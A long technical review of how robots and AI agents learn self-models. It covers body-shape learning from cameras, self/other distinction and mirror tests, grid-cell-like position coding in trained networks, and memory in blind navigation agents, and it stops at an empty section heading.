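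Li and colleagues tested a $300 air-powered soft hand, a flexible wrist-like platform, a rigid hand with 16 joints and a cheap arm with loose gears. The soft hand contains no sensors, according to MIT CSAIL's announcement of the work, *Robots that know themselves*. The rigid hand's own sensors allowed a check, which showed errors under 3° per joint and under 4 millimetres at each fingertip. The cheap arm drew letters in the air with an average error below 6 millimetres.

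The researchers also fixed a rod carrying 350 grams of weights to the soft platform, enough to tilt it at rest. Without retraining, the platform still came within 7.3 millimetres of its target pose. Feedback probably explains much of this, because each new image shows where the platform has moved and the next command can correct the error. The test shows that control tolerates an inaccurate self-model, but not that the self-model accounted for the load.

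The method also assumes that the robot moves slowly enough for momentum to matter little. It fails when something that affects the motion is not visible to the camera. For example, an external view of a walking robot may not show whether a foot is touching the ground.

### Finding the body in a cluttered picture

Training on silhouettes requires separating the robot from its background before learning begins. Hu, Lin and Lipson painted their arms black and blue, placed them in front of a plain background and selected pixels by colour. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tried this colour method on a similar arm in front of leaves, pigeons and a laboratory. They scored each silhouette by dividing the area it shared with the true silhouette by the total area the two covered. The colour method scored between 0.15 and 0.25, while a network trained to recognise the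 robot's pixels, with help from motion cues, scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

Rezvani and colleagues also added blur and two kinds of random noise to the images, which raised the error in predicted body shape three- to fivefold. Filtering the images brought the error almost back to normal, but the researchers matched each filter to a kind of noise they had added themselves. A robot in a dusty building would have to identify the problem with its images before it could choose a filter.

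Clutter is not a barrier in principle. Li and colleagues pasted random photographs behind and in front of their robots during training, and the predictions held up when objects partly hid the robot. Even so, their software first had to mark out the robot, which it did by looking for what moved. In both approaches, the designers' procedure settles which pixels belong to the body, and the self-model learns from the result. (A humanoid robot of 2026 first has to find itself in the picture.)

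### A good picture with the wrong joints

Most of these systems learn by matching images, and a model that reproduces the robot's appearance may still have its joints in the wrong places. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (October 2026) tested for this with an explicit model that represents the robot's surface as many small coloured blobs called 3D Gaussians. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) had already used such blobs to model a robot link by link from ordinary photographs. In the 2026 model, each blob belongs to one rigid link, and each rotating joint is a line in space around which everything further along the arm turns.

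The researchers built two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that were identical except for these lines, which came from fitting images in one model and from measuring how the end of the arm moved in the other. The two models produced almost equally good pictures, 0.55 decibels apart on a standard scale of image quality, and changing the background from white to black reversed their ranking. But the model with image-fitted lines mispredicted the position of the end of the arm by an average of 34.2 millimetres, compared with 2.5 millimetres for the other. When the simulated arm reached for 200 targets, the image-fitted lines gave a worse result every time.

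One reason is that some movements barely change the picture. For example, a smooth cylinder spinning about its own axis keeps the same outline. On a simulated four-legged robot, incorrect lines even matched the images better than the true ones for three of the 12 joints. This weakens any claim of physical accuracy that rests on image error alone, including the measurements by Hu, Lin and Lipson.

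On a real six-jointed arm, the researchers moved one joint at a time while an external camera tracked a marker on the arm's end. The marker travelled along an arc, whose centre and tilt determined the joint's axis of rotation. The resulting self-model predicted the marker's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated nominal model based on the manufacturer's geometry. The self-model was more accurate in 13 of 15 poses, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

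The self-model's advantage did not carry over to reaching without feedback. On the 12 targets that both models could attempt, its median miss was 6.0 millimetres, compared with 4.8 for the nominal model. Feedback from the marker reduced the self-model's median error from 6.2 to 4.3 millimetres over its 14 targets. The designers also specified which links were connected to each other, whereas the starfish robot of 2006 had to infer this.

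### Self-models on request

Each of these systems has a self-model because its designers chose a property of the body, such as its shape or its movement after a command, and trained a network to predict it. They also wrote the planner that uses the prediction. The experiments are strong evidence that a robot can learn such a model from cameras and that the model is useful for planning and recovering from damage. They provide almost no evidence about whether an agent trained only to earn reward would develop one.

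Of these studies, a side experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to showing a network learn something it was not trained to learn. They took the part of their network that processes joint angles, which had trained only on body shape, and added two small layers to read out the gripper's position. The test error was about 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 for an identical network trained on gripper position from scratch. Learning the body's shape had therefore led the network to represent joint angles in a way that made the gripper easier to locate. However, joint angles already determine where the gripper is, and the gripper is part of the shape that the network was trained to learn.

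## How robots learn which visible body is their own

A robot that learns its shape from pictures must know which part of each picture shows its own body. In the camera studies above, designers solved this by painting the robot, picking out whatever moved, or keeping other bodies out of view. These shortcuts fail when a person or a second robot moves in the same scene. The problem then looks circular, because the robot must find its body before it can learn what that body looks like, but it seems to need to know what the body looks like to find it.

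One way for a robot to identify its own body is to use its motor commands and joint readings, which no onlooker has. Infants seem to use a similar cue. Stoytchev (2011) recounts in *Self-detection in robots* that Flom and Bahrick put luminous dots on the socks of five-month-old infants and showed them only the moving dots on a screen. The infants could distinguish their own leg movements from a recording of another baby's.

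### Matching movement to commands

Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, gave this idea a probabilistic form and developed it further in a 2009 journal paper. Their robot, Nico, had a head and one arm with the proportions of a one-year-old's. For each region its camera picked out, Nico compared the explanations that the region belonged to itself, another person or an inanimate object. The only evidence was whether Nico's motors were running and whether the region was moving.

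| Observation | Probability if self | If another person | If inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors running, region moves | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Motors running, region still | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Motors stopped, region moves | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Motors stopped, region still | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Nico learned the values for self and for inanimate objects. The values for another person are simplified by assuming that the person's muscles are active half the time, independently at each step. The actual model reused Nico's values for self but treated the person's muscle activity as hidden, and took into account that someone who is moving tends to keep moving.

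The update multiplies the probabilities of successive observations. Suppose a region moves in two frames while the motors run and is still in two frames after they stop. The product is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.42, for self, 0.06 for another person and 0.0004 for an inanimate object. Gold and Scassellati weighted these by starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 respectively. After the three results are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of self is 87 per cent. If the region instead moves only when the motors are stopped, the probability is 94 per cent for another person and 1 per cent for self.

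Nico started with every learned value at 0.5 and watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. It then classified its reflection as self after one complete arm movement in all 20 repetitions. It also correctly classified an experimenter whose activity ranged from sitting almost still to juggling. Stoytchev reports that a person who tried to mimic the robot did not confuse the 2009 version.

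Stoytchev's method relied on timing. A robot arm with six coloured markers made 500 random movements and learned that its markers began to move about 1.03 seconds after a command. It classified a marker as its own if the marker reliably moved at that delay after some type of command, and if most of the marker's movements followed a command at that delay. Stoytchev then edited a second robot into the video that repeated the first one's movements 0.66 seconds later. If the first robot had already learned its delay, it easily classified the second robot's markers as not its own. But when the second robot was present during learning, the first robot estimated its delay as 1.36 seconds, which is between the delays of the two robots.

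Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, replaced the yes-or-no signals with a forward model. Their TIAGo robot waved its arm in front of a mirror and spent about ten seconds learning to predict the hand's position in the image from its joint angles. It then accumulated evidence from its prediction errors. Each observation contributed −½ × (error ÷ expected spread)², plus terms for the size of the spread and for whether the motion in the image fitted the action. The first term was −2 for a hand two spreads from its predicted position and −8 for one four spreads away.

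TIAGo avoids the circularity by trying to learn a body model from whatever is moving and accepting that body as its own only if the model predicts well. It classified its reflection as self in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions. When it faced another TIAGo making the same movements at different times, it could not learn a usable model and classified the other robot as not self. It also rejected a person who tried to copy it. As Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge, a perfectly synchronised copy would also be classified as self. The method also relied on a network that the designers had already trained to recognise the image motion produced by the robot's arm, and it could handle only one moving object at a time.

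### What passing a mirror test shows

In the classic mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and touch the mark. Nico and TIAGo instead classified a moving arm in a mirror, which does not require knowing what one's face normally looks like or reaching for a spot on it.

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach for a mark on its face. They trained a network on 800 mirror images to predict the image of the robot's face from the angles of its head. A sticky note on the face then produced a patch of unusually large prediction error. To teach the robot to reach, the researchers moved its arm by hand to marks at various places on its face, and a second network learned which joint angles went with each position in the image.

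The researchers built the system to treat the face in the mirror as the robot's own. If they had replaced the mirror with a second, identical Nao holding its head at the same angle and wearing a sticky note, the first robot would probably have reached for its own face. The robot's success shows that detecting a novel patch and making a learned reach are enough to produce the behaviour, but it is not evidence of self-recognition. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves describe the robot as passing while "side-stepping some of the components needed by engineering them".

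A robot engineered to pass the mirror test can still show something about what the test requires. Gold and Scassellati argued that Nico's success counts against the theory that recognising oneself in a mirror requires social understanding, since Nico had none. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati calls Nico's method "this dumb simple algorithm". Their conclusion about the task is fair, but it leaves open how chimpanzees or children recognise themselves. Lanillos and colleagues quote Anderson and Gallup's objection that programming a robot to simulate features of self-recognition does not show that the underlying mechanisms are related.

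A robot that succeeds with one mirror does not necessarily understand reflections in general. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed mirrors around the workspace of five current robot-control systems. Average success at handling objects fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, and some robots reached for reflected objects. The study tested object handling rather than self-recognition. Researchers have separately given mirror tasks to vision-language agents.

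### Matching posture to a silhouette

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (June 2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues combined finding the robot's body with learning its full shape. They used a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 29 joints, and a fixed camera about two metres in front of it. Existing segmentation software, SAM 3, cut out two silhouettes, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot. The system had to choose the robot's silhouette without labels identifying it.

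One network, the state encoder, turns the 29 joint angles and the robot's heading into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second network turns each silhouette into a vector of the same length. The dot product of two vectors measures their similarity, and the system picks the silhouette whose vector is more similar to the state vector. The researchers left the robot's position on the floor out of the input and rescaled and centred every silhouette, so the system could not learn to favour a body based on its position, such as the one on the left.

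The training signal comes from time. Suppose the joint readings correspond to a raised left arm. In the picture from that moment, one of the silhouettes must have a raised left arm, even if nobody has marked which. In pictures from other moments, there is usually no such silhouette. Training therefore rewards the network for matching each joint state to its own picture rather than to the other pictures in a batch of 32:

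loss = −log[exp(*s*ₒ / 0.01) ÷ Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / 0.01)]

Here *s*ₒ is the similarity between the joint state and its own picture, and the sum in this contrastive loss runs over all 32 pictures. The other body's posture changes independently of the robot's joints, so attending to it does not help reduce the loss.

Each picture contains two silhouettes, so the method first combines their vectors into a weighted average, with each weight proportional to exp(similarity / 0.003). If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the weights are about 97 and 3 per cent, so even a small difference in similarity makes one silhouette dominate the average. With 0.3 in place of 0.003, the weights would be almost equal, and accuracy beside a human fell to 69 per cent in that version.

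The researchers trained and tested the system separately on 25,667 real frames of the robot with a person and 9,000 simulated frames of two identical humanoids. They also gave general vision-language models the same scenes and joint angles, without training them on the task. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Robot beside a human | Robot beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
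| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| Trained, averaging similarities equally | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| Full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |

The result beside a human is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network could score well by learning to recognise robot-shaped silhouettes. It is also the best result among several design variations, some of which scored much lower, so it may slightly overstate performance. When the other body is an identical robot, shape can't distinguish the two, and the system has to match posture and heading to the joint readings. The robot's own state varies independently of the other body's in that test, so success is evidence that the system has information about the agent as distinct from the world. "Self" here means whichever body the joint readings come from, so if an experimenter supplied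 the other robot's readings, the system should pick the other robot.

Because the method compares postures, it can work on a single still frame, whereas Nico needed to observe movement. But two identical robots in the same pose, facing the same way, would produce the same input, so humanoids moving in unison would be much harder to tell apart. Close matches were probably rare in Chen and colleagues' work, because they drew the two simulated robots' poses from separate pools and paired them at random.

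Without training, the vision-language models could not reliably link a list of joint angles to a visible posture. They might still be able to learn this, since only the specialised system was trained on thousands of frames of this robot. GPT-5.5's score of 43 per cent beside a human is odd, because a model told that it was controlling a robot could simply choose the robot. The way the researchers posed the question may therefore explain some of the failures. The comparison does not cover GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI has since released and that Liu and colleagues tested near mirrors.

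### From the right silhouette to a body model

Chen and colleagues then used the selected silhouettes to train an occupancy field, the kind of body model described in the previous section. To test how much this model depended on picking the right body, they replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with the other body's and retrained it. They scored each model by the overlap between the predicted and true body, where 1 is a perfect match.

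| Correct silhouettes in training | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With the silhouettes that the system had chosen, the overlap was also 0.902. With a modest share of wrong silhouettes, the model kept the robot's main shape but added a faint second body where the other one stood. The collapse at 50 per cent is probably due in part to the scoring, which counted a point as body only if its predicted value exceeded 0.5. When half the silhouettes are wrong, the best prediction for much of the robot's body is close to that cut-off. The mean squared error rose less abruptly, from 0.019 with 60 per cent correct to 0.028 with 50 per cent. Even so, the test shows that the quality of the body model depends on how reliably the system chooses the right body.

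The robot then used its body model to reach for a small night-light that a person had placed on a table. The system adjusted the seven joint angles of the left arm until the predicted hand reached the light. The physical hand came within 100 millimetres of the target in 44 of 50 trials, with an average closest distance of 51 millimetres. The researchers chose the 100-millimetre threshold, which would be loose for grasping a cup, because the hand is about 140 millimetres long and could switch on the light from that distance. In a harder task, the arm had to pass through a 200-millimetre-wide round hole in a board. The planner used the body model to reject poses that would hit the board, and the hand reached the light in 10 of 14 set-ups.

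Chen and colleagues also had the robot copy human postures, with an average error of 36 millimetres across 50 poses. An external support held the robot up because the model describes only geometry. It can predict where a raised leg will be, but not whether raising it will make the robot fall.

### What the designers still supplied

The researchers present the method as needing no prior model of the body, and the robot did not receive its link lengths or a formula for its movements. It still had some help, because the body model's network grouped the joints into torso, arms and legs, the posture-copying task scaled human limbs to the robot's known dimensions, and SAM 3 identified the candidate bodies. One of the two candidates was always the robot, so the system never had to conclude that its body was out of view. Some agents trained among other agents must predict what those agents will do,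 but this system only had to reject the other body.

The outside camera is a larger limitation. It gives the robot a bystander's view, whereas a robot looking through its own cameras usually sees little more than its hands and arms. Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Baby Sophia*, gave a simulated infant this narrower view. While the infant moved at random for 10,000 steps, software tracked coloured blobs in the images from its two eyes and labelled a blob as a hand if its motion correlated with the joint signals at more than 0.6. The software then recognised the hands by their colour and size, so it would probably have accepted another infant's hands too. When reinforcement learning rewarded the infant for keeping both hands in view, it held its left hand in front of its eyes over 98 per cent of the time and almost never looked at its right.

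## 2016 to 2022: position signals in agents trained to navigate

For nearly all the robots described so far, engineers chose what the self-model should predict and trained a network to predict it. Agents that learn to navigate for reward made it possible to test whether a network would encode its own position without being explicitly trained to do so. Robots conventionally navigate by simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which software explicitly estimates the robot's position while it builds a map. By 2016, researchers were training single networks to turn images directly into actions, without a separate module for estimating position. An agent of this kind that reached its goal might have learned only reflexes, such as following the left-hand wall or turning right at a certain picture, or it might have learned to track its position in its activations.

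### Reading position from maze agents

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents in three-dimensional mazes with a first-person view. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal, then reappeared at a random place and had to find the goal again. It also earned 1 or 2 points for each piece of fruit it reached along the way. The goal never moved in some mazes and moved only between episodes in others.

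The simplest agent had no memory, and a second had an LSTM, a common type of recurrent memory. A third had two layers of recurrent memory and also received its velocity, previous action and previous reward. Versions of this third agent trained on extra prediction tasks, or auxiliary losses, alongside the reward. One task was to predict a coarse 4-by-16-pixel depth map from the colour image. Another, loop closure, was to predict whether the agent had returned to a place after leaving it. The loop-closure labels come from the agent's past positions, so that loss, unlike the depth loss, directly encourages self-location.

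The researchers then fitted a linear probe to each agent's final layer to identify the agent's square, out of 50 in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in an I-shaped maze. These are the probe's accuracies for the best-scoring agent of each kind. The third agent has the depth loss on its memory and no loop-closure loss.

| Maze | No memory | LSTM | Two-layer memory, velocity and depth loss |
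|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, moving goal | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, moving goal | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

In the small maze with a fixed goal, the probe was 64 per cent accurate for the memoryless agent, so a single picture reveals a lot about position. That figure is a far better baseline than the 2 per cent expected from guessing among 50 squares. The third agent's lead over it suggests that memory contributed a good deal. When that agent reappeared somewhere new, the probe's output was uncertain at first and became nearly certain as the agent moved around. However, Mirowski and colleagues reported decoding for this architecture only with an auxiliary loss, so the accuracies do not separate the contributions of the velocity input, the second memory layer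 and the extra training.

Agents without memory also did well in the small maze with a fixed goal, averaging 83 per cent of an expert human's score. Memory was more useful when the goal moved. The third agent took an average of 14.0 seconds to find the goal for the first time and 7.1 seconds to find it again, compared with 11.0 and 9.9 seconds for the memoryless agent. In the large maze with a moving goal, no agent was faster at finding the goal again.

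In the I-shaped maze, position was easier to decode from the LSTM agent than from the third agent, but the LSTM agent scored lower (203 points versus 269). The arms at diagonally opposite corners look almost alike, and the same sequence of turns leads to both, so an agent can use one routine for both arms and has little need to tell them apart. Plots of the memory activations fit this explanation. They show four clusters for the four goal locations in the LSTM agent, but only two in a version of the third agent. An agent trained for reward may therefore discard position information that the task does not require.

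### Networks trained to report their position

A separate line of work started from neuroscience. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2008) write that rodents path-integrate well enough to return home in a roughly straight line. The entorhinal cortex, a part of the rat's brain, contains grid cells. Each grid cell fires whenever the rat stands on any corner of an imaginary triangular grid covering the floor.

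One grid cell cannot tell the rat where it is, because it fires in many places, but groups of cells with different spacings can. Suppose a corridor has 12 squares numbered 0 to 11. A group of three cells, numbered 0 to 2, repeats every three squares, and a group of four, numbered 0 to 3, repeats every four. At square 7, cell 1 of the first group and cell 3 of the second are active, since those are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. No other square produces this pair. A step to the right advances each group by one cell, giving 2 and 0, the code for square 8. Seven cells are enough for 12 squares, whereas place cells that each mark a single location would need 12. The update is also the same everywhere, which makes the code convenient for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) set out the general form of this argument in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*

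Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction, penalising the squared error. Some units became active at regularly spaced locations, as grid cells do in rats, and others along walls or in parallel bands. The regular patterns were roughly rectangular in a square arena, although rat grid cells usually fire in a triangular pattern even there. These regular patterns appeared only when the researchers added noise to the network and penalised high activity.

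Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained an LSTM followed by a layer of 512 units to predict the activities of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which were calculated from the animal's true position and heading. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. By the researchers' measure, 129 of the 512 units resembled grid cells, and the share averaged 23 per cent when they retrained the network 100 times. The grid-like patterns depended on regularisation such as dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer at every step.

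Both studies used position as the training target. The networks received no rewards and did not choose their movements, and they could not succeed without encoding position. Only the form of that encoding was left open, so the results are not evidence that agents trained only for reward learn to represent where they are.

### Shortcuts

Banino and colleagues then built their position network into an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The position network still learned from true positions, while a second recurrent network learned from reward to choose actions. The second network received the current activity of the 512 units, along with a copy of their activity from the last time the agent reached the goal.

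In a square arena, the researchers replaced this stored goal activity with activity sampled at another location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although the goal was not there. This is strong evidence that the agent steers by the code for the goal's position. It probably also uses the matching code for its own position, because a direct route depends on both.

The agent also took shortcuts. In a maze with five doors, it strongly preferred the most direct route when all of them were open. In another maze, it learned to reach the goal while the shortest corridors were closed and hidden from view, then used those corridors when they opened. Comparison agents, including one that received position through place cells, did not reliably do so. The researchers had fixed the weights before testing, so further learning does not explain the shortcuts.

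The evidence that the grid-like pattern itself matters is weaker. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal code harmed navigation more than silencing units that were not grid-like. But the layer also contained units that mainly tracked heading, which carry little information about the goal's location, so the grid-like units might have mattered more because they carried more information about position. A fairer control would be to silence other units from which a probe can recover position equally well.

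### The dispute over training targets

A network can output its position as two coordinates or as the activity of many units, each with a preferred place. In the simplest version with many units, each unit's target activity is a bump, exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the agent's distance from the unit's preferred place and *σ* is the bump's width. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, instead subtracted a wider bump from a narrow one, so the target is positive near the preferred place and negative in a ring around it.

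Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that this choice produces the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the architecture, training method and target. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit above the threshold to count. Networks trained to output coordinates or plain bumps did not develop grids. Those trained on targets with a negative ring sometimes did, most often when the narrow and wide bumps were normalised to the same total.

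The explanation depends on which repeating patterns help the network reproduce its targets. Let *k* be 2π divided by the distance between repeats, measured in widths of the narrow bump. A plain bump contains a pattern of frequency *k* with strength exp(−*k*²/2). Subtracting a bump twice as wide with the same total changes the strength to exp(−*k*²/2) − exp(−2*k*²).

| Distance between repeats | Strength in a plain bump | Strength in a bump with a negative ring |
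|---|---|---|
| No repeats (uniform) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 12.6 widths | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 6.3 widths | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 3.1 widths | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a plain bump, the strongest component is uniform and favours no particular spacing. With the ring, the strongest components repeat about every six or seven widths, so units with that spacing reduce the error most. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, keeping unit activity from going negative then favours a hexagonal arrangement over a square one.

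Several of the 2022 results fit this account. The bump width the researchers chose set the spacing of the grids, and the networks almost always developed a single spacing, whereas rats have several. When the targets were more like real place cells, with varied widths and several preferred places each, the grids disappeared but the networks tracked position just as well.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory had already predicted when grids would and would not appear, and that hexagonal grids emerge robustly under the conditions it specifies. Their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, still lists as its first highlight that networks trained to path-integrate with non-negative activity develop hexagonal grid cells.

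The critics answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023). They argued that the theory explains the targets and has little to do with path integration, since networks with no velocity input also develop grids when trained on the same targets. They also disputed how robust the grids were. The reply had shown grids for bump widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, but grids often vanished when the critics varied the width from 8 to 20 centimetres. The reply's code produced square grids from plain bumps, but when the critics reduced or removed dropout, the grids disappeared and path integration remained good.

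The critics have the better case against the narrow claim that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells, because thousands of networks learned the task without developing them. The theory may still explain why certain targets favour hexagons. It is less reliable for predicting whether a particular network will develop grids, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that many networks inside the predicted range did not.

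The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a grid cell. Sorscher and colleagues had criticised the units found by Banino and colleagues as no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reported a network with 58 grid-like units at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 at a threshold of 0.1. Ten runs with different random seeds produced an average of 30, with a standard deviation of 19. Li, Deng and Wang (2020) reported in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* that even networks trained on non-spatial tasks showed grid-like behaviour. They took this as a sign that the code is widely useful, but it could equally mean that grid-like patterns are weak evidence of navigation.

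### Position without grid cells

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. Dorrell and Whittington, who have developed a theory of their own, conclude that grid cells are best explained by several requirements together. The code must represent position accurately, support path integration and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. In their account, models that only have to encode position can produce hexagonal patterns, but these fall into two groups oriented 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns the patterns, as in rats.

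Networks can now also develop grids without the negative ring. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) instead required movements of equal length in the arena to produce equal changes in the network's activity, whatever the direction of movement. This constraint was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network. This result supports the critics' point that path integration needs additional constraints to produce grids, and shows that those constraints need not be built into the target. No single model yet reproduces all the main features of grid cells.

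A network may have grid-like units without relying on them. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* traced path integration in simulated agents to other units. According to Dorrell and Whittington, such networks can path-integrate without their grid units. Units with band-shaped patterns appear to perform the path integration, by splitting movement on a plane into two one-dimensional problems. In mice, grid cells seem to matter for path integration, because a genetic change that disrupted them but spared other spatial cells impaired it.

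A probe can recover position from networks whose units have hexagonal activity patterns, band-shaped patterns or no recognisable pattern. Failing to find grid cells in an agent is therefore not evidence that it lacks a position estimate. Finding them also does not show that the agent uses such an estimate.

### What a navigation agent needs to encode

A navigating agent might also track things other than its position. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) compared agents trained on two tasks in simulated rooms. One had to find a named kind of object, such as a bowl. The other had to reach a point, and a sensor continuously gave it the distance and direction to that point. Both learned by reinforcement learning, and neither was trained to predict its position.

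The researchers replayed the same human-guided routes through trained and untrained networks. They then fitted probes based on decision trees, which can detect non-linear relationships, to each network's 512 memory units.

For the better of two object-finding agents, the probes predicted better than the untrained baselines whether the target was visible, whether nearby floor was free of obstacles and whether the agent had visited a location before. They did not predict the agent's distance and direction from its starting point any better, so this agent apparently had not learned to keep a running estimate of its displacement. The result is limited because the agent found its target in only 46 per cent of episodes, and the replayed routes included deliberate collisions and detours that it might rarely have made itself. A familiar view may also be enough to recognise a visited place without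 coordinates.

The point-seeking agents carried information about their distance from the start, but the probe's estimate may have been based on their distance to the target. Target distance was decodable even from untrained networks because the sensor supplied it, but not after the researchers replaced the sensor's output with noise.

Dwivedi and colleagues also tested whether the agents used the information their units carried, by holding selected units at their average activity. In the object-finding agent, fixing 10 units linked to target visibility made its routes much less efficient than fixing 50 random units did. In a point-seeking agent, fixing the 50 units most useful for predicting distance from the start reduced success almost to zero. However, six of those units were also among the most useful for predicting distance to the target, and fixing those six alone caused a drastic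 drop in success. The agent needed to know where the target was relative to itself, but the experiment gives little reason to think that it also used its distance from the start. Agents in both tasks could see, and researchers later removed vision to test what memory alone could hold.

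## 2023 to 2026: what navigation agents remember about where they have been

An agent that can see may choose its next move from its current view alone, so its success is weak evidence about its memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ruled this out by training agents without vision, hearing or touch, then examined what the agents' memories contained.

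### A blind agent in an unfamiliar house

The agent was a simulated cylinder, 0.2 metres across and 1.5 metres tall, in digital copies of real houses. At each step it could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. In each episode it had to reach a point such as "5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left of the start". An episode lasted at most 2,000 steps and succeeded if the agent chose to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal.

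At every step, the network received the goal's coordinates, its own exact position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and, within half a metre of the goal, a signal of how close the goal was. Because the network was given its own location, a probe for it would reveal little. The network received no information about walls and no record of where it had been. A three-layer LSTM, whose memory was empty at the start of each episode, had to carry that information from step to step.

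For each step before the agent stopped, it earned

reward = decrease in distance to the goal − 0.001,

with distance measured along the shortest walkable route. Stopping at the goal earned 2.5. Suppose the goal is one metre ahead but behind a wall, and the only route to it leads through a door behind the agent. A step towards the wall lengthens the route by 0.25 metres and earns −0.251, while a step towards the door earns 0.249. The reward therefore depended on the layout of the training houses. It was never an input to the network, though, and the agent could not use it to find its way around the new houses in the test.

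After about two billion steps of training, the blind agent reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of 1,008 episodes in 18 new houses. Its path efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counted as zero, so an agent that walks 16 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 62.5 per cent. A simple rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall in the way always arrived, but its efficiency was only 46.0 per cent, even with outside help in choosing whether to go left or right. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded about as often as the blind agent (94.0 per cent) but had an efficiency of 83.0 per cent.

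The blind agent spent most of each episode close to a wall. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates did not develop this habit. It learned almost perfect routes there but failed completely in any other house. It could store the one house in its weights, whereas an agent facing a new house in every test had to collect information about the house during the episode and hold it in memory.

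### Collisions and past positions

The agent had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision from how far it moved. Suppose it is at (3.00, 2.00), facing along the x-axis, and steps forward. It should arrive at (3.25, 2.00). If the next reading is (3.05, 2.00), something has blocked it. The network needs both readings to detect this, so it has to remember the first until the second arrives.

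A linear probe on the 3,072 values in the agent's memory was 98 per cent accurate at identifying whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe on only ten of those values was 96 per cent accurate. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for guessing, but that baseline is too low if collisions are much rarer than free steps. A plot of the ten values gives better evidence that the memory held information about what the agent's actions had just done. It showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps and two for turns. The researchers did not test the agent with these ten values switched off, so it is unknown whether wall-following depended on them.

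The researchers tested how far back the memory mattered by rebuilding it at every step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent still had its position, its heading and the goal, yet it almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. This is evidence that the agent used information about its past. The exact span is less certain, because cutting off the memory has the same effect as telling the agent that it started the episode somewhere else. Agents trained with a short memory from the start did better than agents whose memory the researchers cut after training. But even a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, did not match an unlimited one.

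Another network learned to predict the agent's past positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps earlier, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a network that received the memory from a different route. Predictions of the agent's position ten steps ahead were also more accurate than this baseline. Predictions further ahead had large errors whenever the agent was about to turn back. This is expected, because an agent trained to hurry would not enter a dead end if its memory already indicated one.

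### Transplanting a memory

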